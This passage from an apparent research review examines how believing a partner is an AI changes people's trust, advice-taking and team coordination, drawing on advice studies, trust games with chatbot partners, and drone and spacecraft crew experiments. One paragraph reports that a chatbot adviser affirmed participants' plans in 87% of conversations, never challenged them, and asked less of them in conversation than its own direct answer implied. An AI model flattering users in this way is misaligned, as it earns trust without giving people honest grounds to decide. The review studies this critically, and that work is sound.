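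Logg and colleagues asked 70 national security professionals and 301 people recruited online to guess a weight and forecast events, such as whether Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm, while the online group gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. The two groups' forecasts were similarly accurate with human advice, but with algorithmic advice the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online group's.

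These experiments measured first reactions to a label. Participants received a single number, could not discuss it and did not see how accurate the algorithm had been, so its errors could not discourage them from relying on it. The experiments also predate chatbots that can explain their advice and answer objections.

### Later tests

Other label comparisons have not always found algorithm appreciation. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalysed data from Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) and found that people changed their beliefs in similar ways whether the advice was labelled human or AI. The paper also raises a problem with label-only comparisons, which require both advisers to give the same advice. A human adviser chosen to resemble an AI is not a typical human adviser, which may distort participants' beliefs about how the advice was produced.

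Equal acceptance rates can also hide a difference in caution. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, participants accepted algorithmic and human advice about equally often but took longer to accept the algorithm's. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold and then decides. The threshold was higher for algorithmic advice, so participants seemed to need more evidence before accepting or rejecting it.

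#### An adviser people trusted but did not follow

With current chatbots, even a large difference in trust may not change what people do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment with 572 people, including those who served as advisers. The decision-makers entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the choice by text with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant and the rest with nobody. The researchers told everyone the truth about their adviser.

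Participants rated the AI as much more trustworthy than the human advisers (*d* = 0.92), which places its average above about 82% of the ratings of humans. They also found it more rational and its advice more convincing. But they did not give different amounts:

| Adviser | Average donation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | £25.80 | £21.90 to £29.70 |
| Human | £28.30 | £24.50 to £32.20 |
| None | £30.40 | £26.20 to £34.50 |

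There is substantial evidence that the AI and human advisers led to equal donations. The data were about five times as probable under equal donations as under a difference. The comparison between the AI and no adviser is less clear, with a factor of only 2.4.

Donations may have been similar because the advice was similar. When advisers suggested a specific amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90, so people who followed their adviser closely would have given about the same under either. Similar donations do not establish equal reliance, since people could have followed both advisers or ignored both. The group without advice donated slightly more than the other two, so there is no sign that either adviser pulled donations up towards the suggested amounts, though advice could still have moved some people up and others down. Measuring weight on advice would show this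 only for conversations in which the adviser named a figure, which about a third of the AI advisers and two-thirds of the human ones never did.

The AI also affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. Participants rated advisers who seemed to agree with them as less manipulative. An adviser like this can earn trust without giving people a reason to change their minds. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the £97, it gave all of it to charity in all 20 attempts, but it was much less demanding in conversation with someone who might want to keep some.

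Maier and colleagues told participants truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a human, so the study cannot separate the effect of that label from the effect of how the advisers behaved. The AI wrote about eight times as many words per conversation as the humans (525 against 65) and more often gave facts and reasons. Everyone who talked to the AI recognised it as an AI, but only 64% of those who talked to a human believed their adviser was human. When the researchers looked only at participants who believed what they had been told, they still found a difference in trust but not in donations.

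Jones and colleagues found that people adopted GPT-5's answers to reasoning questions far more often than those of human advisers. Reasoning questions have correct answers, and a fluent explanation can persuade someone that their own answer is wrong. How much to give to charity depends on a person's values, which an adviser may find harder to change. Jones and colleagues also had their advisers argue for a particular answer, whereas Maier and colleagues left theirs free to agree. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

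### Choosing a human or an AI partner

People may also decide whether to work with an AI before it has given them anything to accept or reject. Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, studied this choice in three experiments with 975 people. They adapted the trust game to let people choose their partner. In each round, a "selector" had 10 points and could keep them or invest them all in one of two candidates. The chosen candidate received 30 points and decided how many to return. Before choosing, the selector could send both candidates the same question and read their replies.

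In mixed groups, half the candidates were people and half were bots running on GPT-4o. Everyone was anonymous and the groupings changed every round, so selectors could learn how humans and bots tended to behave but could not build a relationship with a particular partner.

The bots were better partners, returning 19.1 points on average in the first experiment, while the human candidates returned 11.4. They also wrote much longer replies, so selectors who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds where one was available. Yet when the researchers hid the candidates' identities, selectors expected nearly the same return from both, 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from humans, and did not develop a preference for the bots. The researchers' learning model suggests that selectors attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans and some of the humans' selfishness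 to bots.

In the other two experiments, some groups saw icons that identified each candidate as a human or a bot. The table shows how often selectors chose each kind of partner. In the remaining rounds, they kept their points.

| Experiment and identity | Rounds | Chose a bot | Chose a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, hidden | All | 41% | 45% |
| Second, disclosed | First two | 36% | 53% |
| Second, disclosed | Second half | 54% | 39% |
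| Third, hidden | Second half | 50% | 41% |

Disclosure at first made people avoid the bots, although they did not expect bots to return less. In the first two rounds, selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.1 from humans, a difference that could be due to chance. They seem to have wanted a human partner for some other reason, much as participants thought Guo's robot competent but hesitated to depend on it. With experience, selectors learned that bots returned more and began to prefer them.

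Each condition had only 15 groups, and the results for the early and late rounds were close to the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.038 and 0.045). The third experiment makes them more credible, because it found the same reversal over 18 rounds instead of 10. It also showed that, given enough time, people could come to choose bots more often without the icons. However, selectors in the hidden condition who gave up on human candidates tended to keep their points, whereas those who could see the icons switched to bots.

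Selectors earned more on average when they chose bots, because bots returned more than humans did. At the first experiment's rates of return, a selector who moved one choice in ten from humans to bots would earn about 0.8 points more per round on average. The bots' advantage came from generosity rather than skill, so the experiments do not show whom people would choose for a difficult task. The advantage also depends on how developers train and instruct the AI. Five other leading models behaved much like GPT-4o under the same instructions, but a company could deploy a bot that keeps the money.

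The human candidates did little to win selectors back. In the second experiment, those whose identity was visible returned fewer points as the game went on, which kept their earnings steady even though selectors chose them less often. Over the longer third experiment, their earnings fell.

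## Communication, coordination and team results

Teammates have to coordinate their actions continuously, as well as make individual decisions about whether to accept advice. A team whose members trust each other can still fail because nobody mentioned a change of plan or because two people did the same job. A belief about a partner could affect coordination even if it didn't affect whether people took the partner's advice.

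### How a belief could change coordination

Suppose one person navigates a drone, another flies it and a third takes photographs. The navigator learns that the next photograph needs a low approach, and believes the pilot is an AI.

When the navigator has information the AI pilot needs, they can send it at once or wait to be asked. Researchers call an unprompted message that anticipates a teammate's need a "push", and a request for something overdue a "pull". The navigator may stay silent because they assume the AI already has the information, or because they doubt it would understand the message. Overestimating or underestimating the AI can therefore have the same effect. Pushes would become rarer and pulls more common in the crew's message log, and the pilot would take longer to act on what the navigator knew.

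Researchers use the term implicit coordination for team members predicting each other's needs and adjusting without talking. For example, the photographer can prepare the camera early by predicting what the pilot will do. Imagining being in the pilot's seat helps with a human pilot, but is less useful with a machine that may fly differently, so the photographer may wait and react. In the data, the photographer's actions would then come after the pilot's rather than at the same time.

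Crew members also have to decide how to respond to each other's mistakes. Someone who thinks the AI is unreliable may check or repeat its work, while someone who thinks it rarely errs may leave a mistake uncorrected. Distrust would show up as duplicated tasks or control movements that cancel out, and overconfidence as errors that last longer.

In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke studied three-person crews in which the pilot was always a person. They told some crews that the pilot was a "synthetic" agent and others that the pilot was a human in another place. Musick, O'Neill and colleagues (2021) report in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* that the crews told they had a synthetic pilot performed worse and planned ahead less, although only the description of the pilot differed.

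Musick and colleagues also describe an experiment by Walliser and colleagues (2017). People did worse with a supposed AI than with a human when they expected to be evaluated separately. The difference disappeared when the researchers told them that their performance depended on their partner's. Perhaps people don't assume that an AI is part of their team, and a sentence of instruction can change that.

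Drone crews with a real AI member have also shared less useful information than all-human crews and relied too much on asking for information (pulls). But that AI could handle only a limited range of text, so its teammates may have been adapting to its limits rather than reacting to the label "AI".

### Coordinating without talking

Musick and colleagues had undergraduates play a computer game in teams of three, without any conversation. The players start in different corners of an island and have to collect six objects in as few moves as possible. Three of the objects lie on terrain that only one particular player can cross. The other three lie on open ground, each halfway between two players, who must work out which of them will fetch it.

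Every player was human. In 15 teams the players knew this, and in 16 teams each player believed that the other two were AI agents. In another 15, two participants each knew that the other was human but thought that the third player, a trained assistant posing as an ordinary participant, was an AI. The paper reports 100 participants, although these teams would require 123.

The researchers interviewed each team after it had played 15 maps of increasing difficulty. At first, players in every condition planned their own route and changed it if someone else's move got in the way. Most players who knew their teammates were human said they later began to predict where the others would go. One described fetching objects slightly out of their way because a teammate would have had to go even further out of theirs. Players who thought they had two AI teammates mostly kept reacting to their teammates'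 moves. They made only weak attempts to signal through their own moves and rarely developed a shared idea of how to divide the work.

These players may have confirmed each other's expectations, since everyone on the team wrongly believed they were playing with AI. A player who waited for a teammate to move would look to that teammate like an AI that acts only after someone else does.

The evidence comes from interviews that averaged less than seven minutes. The two researchers who conducted them had also run the sessions, so they knew what each team believed. Also, reacting does not necessarily lead to a worse score in this game, because players could skip a turn to wait and watch without adding to the team's total, as a move would.

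### A spacecraft with a supposed AI on board

Waiting does much more harm in the task that Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) used in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*. Three people in separate rooms fly a virtual spacecraft through a series of rings. One steers left and right, one steers up and down, and one sets the speed. Each has a different partial view, and random turbulence keeps pushing the craft off course. A trial has five large rings, then five medium ones, then five small ones. It ends when the team misses or hits a ring or runs out of time.

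Ten teams had three participants. In the other 12, two participants flew with "Alice", who always controlled the speed. An instructional video introduced Alice as a state-of-the-art AI that could talk to them, but Alice was an expert experimenter with an electronically altered voice. Each team attended three sessions and could pass up to 2,025 rings in total. Teams could not talk in some trials, could use only command words such as "left" or "faster" in others, and could speak freely in the rest.

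The teams with Alice passed fewer rings. In the table, *g* is calculated from the reported *F* values and the number of teams, and a positive value means that the all-human teams did better.

| Rings passed | *F*(1, 20) | *p* | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 23.28 | 0.0001 | 1.99 |
| Large rings (easy) | 0.62 | 0.441 | 0.32 |
| Medium rings | 5.72 | 0.027 | 0.99 |
| Small rings (hard) | 4.40 | 0.049 | 0.86 |
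| First session | 2.72 | 0.115 | 0.68 |
| Second session | 11.26 | 0.003 | 1.38 |
| Third session | 14.35 | 0.001 | 1.56 |
| No talking | 13.26 | 0.002 | 1.50 |
| Command words only | 12.06 | 0.002 | 1.43 |
| Free speech | 13.92 | 0.001 | 1.54 |

A *g* of 1.99 is very large. If scores follow a bell curve, about 98% of all-human teams would beat the average team with Alice. The estimate is rough because there were only 22 teams, and the 95% interval runs from about 1 to 3.

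Qin and colleagues conclude that an AI teammate does more harm as the task gets harder, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for an overall gap. The gap was no larger on small rings than on medium ones, and a significant gap at one difficulty level but not at another does not show that the gap differs between them. Also, under the rule for ending a trial, a team that misses the eighth ring scores nothing on the five small rings without attempting them, so a low score on small rings may only reflect earlier failures.

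The results for the three difficulty levels also fit badly with the overall result. If a team's total is the sum of its rings at each level, *F* for the total can exceed the sum of the three separate values (0.62 + 5.72 + 4.40 = 10.7) only if, among teams of the same kind, those that did better at one level tended to do worse at another. That is unlikely, because a team has to pass the easy rings to reach the hard ones. Unless the researchers scored the levels differently from the total, the overall gap is probably smaller than two standard deviations.

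#### More steering and less talk

Both participants who steered pressed their controls far more often when they flew with Alice (*F* = 44.3 for left and right, 36.4 for up and down). Alice pressed hers about as often as the humans in the same role (*F* = 0.11). Qin and colleagues suggest that participants were trying to make up for weaknesses they saw in Alice.

Only Alice could change the speed, so they could not have been taking over that job. They may have been correcting their own steering because they could not predict how fast the craft would go next, or they may have steered in a different style. The researchers counted each press once, however long it lasted, so someone who tapped repeatedly would record more presses than someone who held the control down.

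The extra presses alone do not explain the lower scores. The difference in presses was very large on the easy rings (*F* = 42.4 and 37.2), where the two kinds of team scored about the same, and much smaller on the hard ones (*F* = 4.9 and 6.1).

Teams with Alice also talked less often (*p* = 0.048) and for less time (*p* = 0.015), but they did not necessarily coordinate worse. *Collaborating with AI Agents* points out that an AI teammate doesn't need rapport, emotional support or help getting over a quarrel, so people can drop that kind of talk without losing useful information. However, a drop in small talk cannot account for the whole difference in the spacecraft, because teams with Alice also spoke for less time in the trials that allowed only command words (*p* = 0.026).

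Less talk cannot be the main reason for the lower scores either, because the gap was just as large when nobody could speak. Poor anticipation of teammates' actions could explain a gap that persists without speech. In *Teaming with AI*, Qin and Sajda trained a model to predict a team member's next control movement from the other members' recent behaviour and bodily signals. Among all-human teams, those whose members were easier to predict performed better. Predictability may improve performance, but good performance may also make members easier to predict, because a team that is flying well has fewer sudden corrections to make.

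Participants' opinions of Alice improved, but their teams' results did not catch up. After the first session, they rated Alice less helpful (*p* = 0.038) and less of a leader (*p* = 0.009) than the humans in the same role. By the third session, these differences were negligible and trust in Alice had risen reliably (*p* = 0.0007), but the gap in rings passed was, if anything, wider. The helpfulness and leadership ratings were crude, with only three possible answers, but they provide no evidence that teams with Alice did worse because they still thought badly of it.

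#### Other differences between the teams

The belief that Alice was an AI is only one possible cause of the lower scores. The researchers ran the all-human teams in a first phase and the teams with Alice in a second, instead of assigning people to conditions at random. Differences between the phases in who was recruited or how sessions were run could also have contributed to the gap.

The exclusions could also have skewed the comparison. The analysis leaves out 13 of the 23 all-human teams but only one of the 13 teams with Alice. Five of the all-human teams were left out because someone did not complete all three sessions, and eight because of technical problems. If less committed teams were more likely to drop out, the remaining all-human teams were better than usual.

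Alice was also an expert, while the human in the same role was a beginner, which makes the lower scores more surprising. Alice may have flown at a speed that suits experts. The number of times Alice pressed the controls does not show how fast the craft went. If it went faster, the other two would have had to steer more and would have missed more rings, whatever they believed about Alice. In the all-human teams, all three learned the task together, which may be why those teams pulled ahead after the first session.

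Alice also used a monitor instead of a headset and spoke less often than the humans who controlled the speed (*p* = 0.046), which accounts for part of the drop in talk. Because the same person played Alice every time, any quirk in how that person flew affected all 12 teams.

The experiment provides strong evidence that teams with Alice did worse, but no team flew with the same expert presented as a human, so the evidence that the AI label was the reason is weak.

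### Believed and actual identity in bomb defusal

The bomb-defusal experiment mentioned earlier, from a doctoral thesis at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, can better separate the effect of having an AI teammate from the effect of believing you have one. Each participant solved timed puzzles with a human teammate and with an AI, and the researcher misled some participants about which was which.

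Participants made fewer mistakes and completed more puzzles in less time with the human teammate than with the AI. They also rated the team's performance higher when the teammate was human, whether they believed it was a human or an AI. The simplest explanation is that the AI was worse at the task.

Trust instead depended on AI literacy, which the thesis defines as familiarity and comfort with AI. Participants with high AI literacy trusted AI teammates less and human teammates more, while those with low AI literacy did the opposite. If a sample contains similar numbers of both, their preferences can cancel out and leave no average gap in trust, even though most people have a clear preference. This might be one reason pooled results on trust are hard to interpret.

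The more literate participants seem to have had the more accurate view, since the AI did lead to worse results. They may have known more about the mistakes such systems make. But participants already differed in literacy before the study, so another difference between the groups, such as age or occupation, could also explain the pattern.

### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

People can also fail to coordinate because they expect too little goodwill from a partner or cannot guess what the partner will choose. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations by having 2,905 people play five economic games in pairs. In each game, either the other player made the decision or ChatGPT made it on that player's behalf. The other player received the money in both cases, so participants who were less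 generous to ChatGPT left a person with less money.

In the versions that disclosed who was deciding, participants made one choice for each possibility. The table combines these versions.

| Participant's decision | Other player decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sends money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned (0 to 6) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
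| Stag hunt: cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Ultimatum game: amount offered (0 to 10) | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: lowest acceptable offer (0 to 10) | 4.12 | 4.17 |
| Coordination game: makes the most popular choice | 69% | 60% |

All seven differences are statistically reliable, with participants less generous, less cooperative, more demanding or harder to predict when ChatGPT decided. Most of the effects are small. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by seven percentage points, slightly less than the drop of about ten that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found when they labelled a partner as a bot.

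#### Cooperating with a partner that always cooperates

ChatGPT cooperated every time in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, but the games give people different incentives to cooperate with it. In this prisoner's dilemma, betraying a cooperative partner earns a player 8 units instead of 5, and betraying an uncooperative partner earns 3 instead of 1. A player always earns more by betraying, so people who betrayed ChatGPT may have expected it to cooperate and taken advantage.

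In the stag hunt, two players who cooperate earn 8 units each, and two who refuse earn 4 each. If only one cooperates, that player earns 1 and the other earns 5. Let *q* be the probability that the partner cooperates. Cooperating then pays more on average if:

8*q* + 1(1 − *q*) > 5*q* + 4(1 − *q*)

This simplifies to *q* > 0.5, so a player who wants to earn as much as possible should cooperate whenever the partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Selfishness alone is no reason to refuse, so the drop from 76% to 70% suggests that some people wrongly doubted ChatGPT would cooperate. Each time they refused, they earned 3 units less and ChatGPT's player earned 7 units less.

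Distrust of ChatGPT was more reasonable in the trust game, where players chose whether to send 2 units. Dvorak and colleagues found that ChatGPT often sent money but returned little, so people who trusted it less were partly right.

#### The coordination game

In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets without talking. Both earn 5 units if they pick the same planet and 2 if they do not. No planet is better than another, so the only way to do well is to guess what the partner will pick. Most people picked Earth.

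If *p* is the probability that the partner picks the same planet, a player earns 2 + 3*p* units on average. A player who picked Earth with a human partner could expect about 2 + 3(0.69) = 4.1 units. ChatGPT rarely picked Earth, so a player who picked it with ChatGPT could expect little more than 2. ChatGPT's involvement therefore lowered average earnings in this game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, its steady cooperation raised average earnings despite people's reactions.

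People lost almost nothing by picking Earth 9 points less often with ChatGPT, because Earth was a poor choice with that partner. Dvorak and colleagues nevertheless counted Earth as the better choice in their summary index of payoffs, whoever was deciding. In their first comparison, this index was 0.69 for decisions directed at a person and 0.65 for those directed at ChatGPT. Part of that small gap comes from this game, in which people were right to expect something unusual from ChatGPT. They could not know which planet it would pick, much as a drone crew may know that its AI pilot flies differently but not how.

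#### When nobody knows who decides

In a third version of the experiment, players could secretly hand their decision to ChatGPT. Their partners knew this and correctly expected it to be common, as players handed over 41% of these decisions. People who did not know whether a human or ChatGPT was deciding still behaved much as they did towards a human, with a payoff index of 0.71. They played differently when they were told that an AI was deciding.

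The disclosed versions may exaggerate the effect, because people who make two choices side by side may feel they should choose differently in each. The experiment also used a January 2023 version of ChatGPT, and participants received no feedback between games. They therefore could not learn that it always cooperated, whereas participants in Jiang and colleagues' study eventually learned that bots returned more money.

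### Weighing the damage to results

In the studies Zhou and colleagues pooled, people performed about equally well with human and AI partners. The economic games do not contradict this, because they measure generosity and guesswork more than skill. The spacecraft and drone experiments are harder to reconcile with this result. However, the pooled studies covered only pairs, so their average does not rule out that an AI label disrupts teams of three whose members depend on each other from moment to moment.

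An AI label did not detectably affect performance in Georganta and Ulfert's teams of three, but those teams worked by text chat, where asking for missing information takes only a few seconds. In the spacecraft task, the same delay can make a team miss a ring. An AI label might therefore affect results mainly when a team has no time to fix small coordination failures. Researchers could test this by giving labelled teams the same task with and without a time limit.

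The evidence that the AI label alone can harm team results comes mostly from the drone crews studied by Demir and colleagues. The spacecraft teams differed in too many other ways to isolate the label's effect, and the island game's interviews do not show how well the teams scored. This is too little evidence to conclude that believing a teammate is an AI generally makes teams worse, but it does give reason to doubt that the pooled result applies to fast, closely linked work.

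A capable AI can also more than make up for any loss of coordination. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) compared teams in a simulated emergency response. Mixed human-AI teams outscored all-human teams, and all-AI teams did best. Yet people in the mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did. In the spacecraft study, by contrast, participants came to appreciate Alice, but their teams did not catch up with the all-human teams.

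## Stress, time pressure and high workload

The drone and spacecraft crews that did worse with a supposed AI had difficult jobs and very little time. Either difficulty or time pressure could make an AI label more harmful, but researchers do not always separate the two. Sullivan (2021), in *Effects of Time Pressure, Cognitive Anchoring, and Social Priming on Trust*, points out that current models of trust in automation treat time pressure as part of workload. Research on trust between people instead treats stress as a state that changes how people read signs of trustworthiness.

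### Five conditions

In the luggage screening example, an unseen partner sends the screener "safe" or "search" for each bag. The task is difficult if the bags are so full that a weapon is hard to spot. Time pressure is a limit on how long the screener can look, such as three seconds per image. A second task, such as remembering a string of digits while checking bags, adds a demand that psychologists call cognitive load. Stakes are high when a mistake has serious consequences, such as an injury or the loss of the screener's job. Acute stress is a response of the body and mind that can include sweating, anxiety and a rise in the hormone cortisol.

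Stress depends on the person as well as the situation. An experienced screener may stay calm at a busy checkpoint, while a new screener may panic at a quiet one because a supervisor is watching.

Stress can also create a sense of time pressure. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski had 42 university students make decisions with objectively right answers, both under stress and in a calm condition. Higher cortisol levels led to worse decisions and made students feel short of time more often. Experimenters who study stress may therefore also be studying felt time pressure.

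### Leaning on the partner or watching it more closely

People under pressure might rely on whichever partner they think is competent, because they can't check everything themselves. Or they might go by first impressions and more closely monitor a partner they already doubted, which will often be the AI.

These predictions sound incompatible, but a simple model shows how both could be true of the same person. Suppose the partner sends "safe" and the screener can accept this or take a second look. Let *p* be the probability, in the screener's opinion, that the partner is right, *s* the chance that a second look would catch an error, *L* the cost of an error that nobody catches, and *c* the cost of looking. A second look is worthwhile if:

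(1 − *p*) × *s* × *L* > *c*

In an invented example, an uncaught error costs £20 and a second look catches half of all errors. The screener thinks a human partner is right 90% of the time and an AI 80% of the time. A second look is therefore worth £1 with the human (0.1 × 0.5 × £20) and £2 with the AI. If the time it takes is worth 50p, the screener checks both partners. If that time is worth £1.50, the screener checks only the AI, and if it is worth £3, the screener checks neither. Time becomes more valuable as it gets shorter, so labelling a partner as human or AI at first makes no difference to reliance, then makes one, and then stops making one.

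The other conditions change different parts of the sum.

| Condition | What changes | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| Harder task | *s* falls, and *p* may fall too | Less, unless the partner also seems much less accurate |
| Less time | *c* rises | Less |
| A second task | *c* rises and *s* may fall | Less |
| Higher stakes | *L* rises | More |
| Acute stress | *s* may fall, or *c* may seem higher | Uncertain |

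Suppose, for example, that a second look costs a screener £1.50 and is worth £1 with the human and £2 with the AI. The screener checks only the AI. If the stakes double, a second look is worth £2 with the human and £4 with the AI, so the screener checks both.

The model assumes that people keep weighing costs and benefits sensibly under pressure. If they fall back on first impressions instead, they should also pay less attention to how well the partner is performing. Similarly, *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) describes how people in emergencies often have to decide whether to trust an AI before it has any track record, and how this quick trust is fragile. When workload is high and the AI's behaviour is unclear, trust may drop even though the AI is performing correctly. Researchers can test for this by varying the partner's accuracy as well as its label.

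### Better results on the hardest maps

*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* (Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues, 2023) reports scores from the island game that Musick and colleagues used. Seventy-five undergraduates played in 30 teams of three. Half the teams consisted of three participants who knew their teammates were human. In the other half, two participants played with a hidden human operator whom they believed to be an AI. Each team played 15 rounds at three levels of difficulty.

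A team's score was the average number of moves its participants made, excluding the operator's, and lower scores are better. *A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (Shi, 2023) reproduces the averages. The last column of the table converts each difference to Hedges' *g*, which is positive where the all-human teams did better.

| Average moves | All-human teams | Teams with a supposed AI | Hedges' *g* |
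|---|---|---|---|
| All maps | 357.7 | 362.9 | 1.04 |
| Easy maps | 106.3 | 110.9 | 2.37 |
| Medium maps | 118.8 | 124.4 | 1.67 |
| Hard maps | 133.0 | 127.8 | −1.83 |

Participants who believed they had an AI teammate did worse overall but better on the hardest maps. The values of *g* are very large because scores varied little among teams of the same kind. The differences in the number of moves are modest, at 4–5% on each level and 1.5% overall. In one passage, Shi interprets the higher total number of moves as a slight advantage for the teams with a supposed AI, but this contradicts both the aim of the game and the rest of the critique.

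Participants with a supposed AI teammate also thought their team had less of a shared understanding (10.1 against 7.0 in all-human teams, on a scale where lower is better). But their actual understanding was about as similar as in the all-human teams. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity was 0.52 against 0.50 for ideas about the task and 0.26 against 0.31 for ideas about the team, and chance could explain both differences.

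Schelble and colleagues conclude that the label lowered opinions of the team because it led to worse play on the medium maps. The association between the label and these opinions fell from 0.37 to 0.14 once they accounted for medium-map scores. However, people may instead have played worse because they thought their team worked badly together. It is also odd that good results on the hard maps did not improve opinions of the team.

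#### Whose moves count

The reversal could have arisen because the researchers counted only the participants' moves. On the hard maps, the hidden operator may have fetched more of the objects that either player could reach, so participants would have needed fewer moves even if the whole team needed just as many. Participants might also have left the awkward objects to the supposed AI because they thought it could handle them, which would fit with people relying on a capable partner under pressure. The teams' total moves, including the operator's, would show whether the teams did better.

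Practice could also explain the reversal. Musick and colleagues' teams played the maps in order of increasing difficulty. If these teams did too, they played the hard maps last, when participants had had the most time to learn how their supposed AI teammate played. The two papers may even describe the same teams, since they share three authors and both studied 15 all-human teams and 15 teams in which two participants played with a supposed AI. If so, the interviews and the scores come from the same experiment and are not independent evidence.

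### Why the spacecraft teams showed the opposite

In the spacecraft study, teams with the supposed AI did about as well as all-human teams on the easy rings and worse on the harder ones. Teams could encounter hard rings from the first trial, and the gap did not close over three sessions. Practice could explain why the island game's results were different only if people can learn to work around an AI in a turn-based game but not in continuous flight.

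A better explanation is that waiting hurts performance in the spacecraft but not on the island, where a player can skip a turn without adding to the team's moves. On an easy map, players who correctly predict where a teammate is going save moves by planning around it. On a hard map, players are more likely to predict wrongly and set off for an object that someone else reaches first. Players who wait to see what an AI does, rather than trying to predict it, would avoid these wasted trips. In the spacecraft, waiting means missing the ring, and smaller rings leave less room for a late correction.

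This explanation fits Musick and colleagues' interviews, in which players with two supposed AI teammates mostly reacted to what the others did. If it is correct, participants with a supposed AI teammate should have skipped more turns than others on the hard maps, which the researchers could check in the game's records.

The scores also measure different things. A spacecraft team's score depended on all three pilots, including the supposed AI, while the island score covered only the participants. This difference remains the simplest explanation until someone compares total moves. "Difficulty" also meant a more complicated plan in one study and a smaller target in the other, so there is no strong reason to expect the same result.

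### Advice on harder questions

Experiments on advice are easier to interpret because the partner's behaviour can be exactly the same whether it is labelled AI or human. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), published before chatbots were common, reports three experiments in which 1,500 participants estimated how many people were in a photograph. After a first guess, participants saw a number and then guessed again. They were told the number came from either an algorithm that had learned from 5,000 pictures or the average guess of 5,000 people.

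In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct answer. Participants in the first gave it about 0.11 more weight when it came from the algorithm. In the second, everyone received both kinds of advice, and the gap on easy photographs was only 0.03, which could be due to chance. But in all three experiments, the gap was larger on difficult photographs, by 0.036, 0.038 and 0.037. The confidence interval for each of these increases comes close to zero, but together they average 0.037, with an interval from about 0.02 to 0.06.

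Difficulty reliably increased reliance on the algorithm more than reliance on the crowd, but the difference was small. In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on difficult photographs than on easy ones, and the algorithm's advice 0.17 more, so most of the increase was common to both sources. If someone's first guess was off by 100 people, the extra 0.04 of weight on the algorithm's advice for a difficult photograph reduced the error by about four people.

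In the third experiment, half the advice was twice the correct number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight than the good advice, by 0.11 when it came from the crowd and about 0.15 when it came from the algorithm. Nobody told them which advice was bad, so they must have judged it by how plausible it looked.

These results support the idea that people rely more on a competent partner when a task is hard. But the human source was a group of 5,000 people, not a teammate, and people may reasonably think software counts a dense crowd better than they do. Bogert and colleagues note that earlier studies found either that difficulty had no effect or that people relied less on algorithms for difficult tasks.

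#### When a human and a machine disagree

In an earlier experiment, Pearson and two colleagues (2016) had 126 people choose the safest route for a military convoy using conflicting advice from an automated tool and a human. Participants trusted the tool less as workload increased, and they trusted the human more as perceived risk increased.

This fits the prediction that people under pressure fall back on distrusting machines. It also suggests that workload and stakes affect trust differently, since one changed opinions of the tool and the other changed opinions of the human. But choosing between two advisers is different from deciding whether to check one. Someone choosing between two may pick the human, for example, because a human can share the blame if the convoy is attacked, even if both seem equally able.

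### Advice against the clock

The evidence on time pressure is thinner, and two of the three experiments come from student theses. *Unveiling users' algorithm trust* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used questionnaires and behavioural experiments to study how time pressure and cognitive load affect trust in algorithms. According to a summary in *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, time pressure made participants trust algorithms more and take more advice from an AI, while cognitive load had no effect on trust in algorithms. If this is right, researchers should not use a timer and a memory task interchangeably.

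One possible reason is that people may spend longer considering an algorithm's advice, as they did with advice about X-rays in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*. A deadline would cut this extra time short. The shorter time could raise reliance if people use the extra time to look for reasons to reject the advice, but it would lower reliance if they use it to convince themselves that the advice is sound.

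#### An adviser who is right 60% of the time

van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, examined this more closely. Seventy-four participants judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either a supposed AI or a supposed human. Each participant received advice that was right 60% of the time and advice that was right 80% of the time, and worked both with enough time and under time pressure.

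The thesis uses the same kind of evidence-gathering model as the X-ray study, but its main results concern the model's starting point, which represents which way a person leans before looking at the evidence. Someone who starts close to "agree" needs much less evidence to accept the advice than to reject it.

| Adviser | Advice right 60% of the time | Advice right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | With enough time, participants leaned towards disagreeing. Time pressure reduced this. | Time pressure did not increase reliance. |
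| Human | Time pressure did not reliably increase agreement. | Time pressure increased agreement. |

Time pressure reduced participants' aversion to the poor AI adviser but did not make them rely more on the good one. The pattern was almost the reverse for the human adviser.

If each pattern had two possible answers, it was a mistake to tend to disagree with the poor AI adviser. Advice that is right 60% of the time is weak evidence for the recommended answer, but doing the opposite would be right only 40% of the time. In this respect, hurried participants treated the AI more sensibly than those with time to think.

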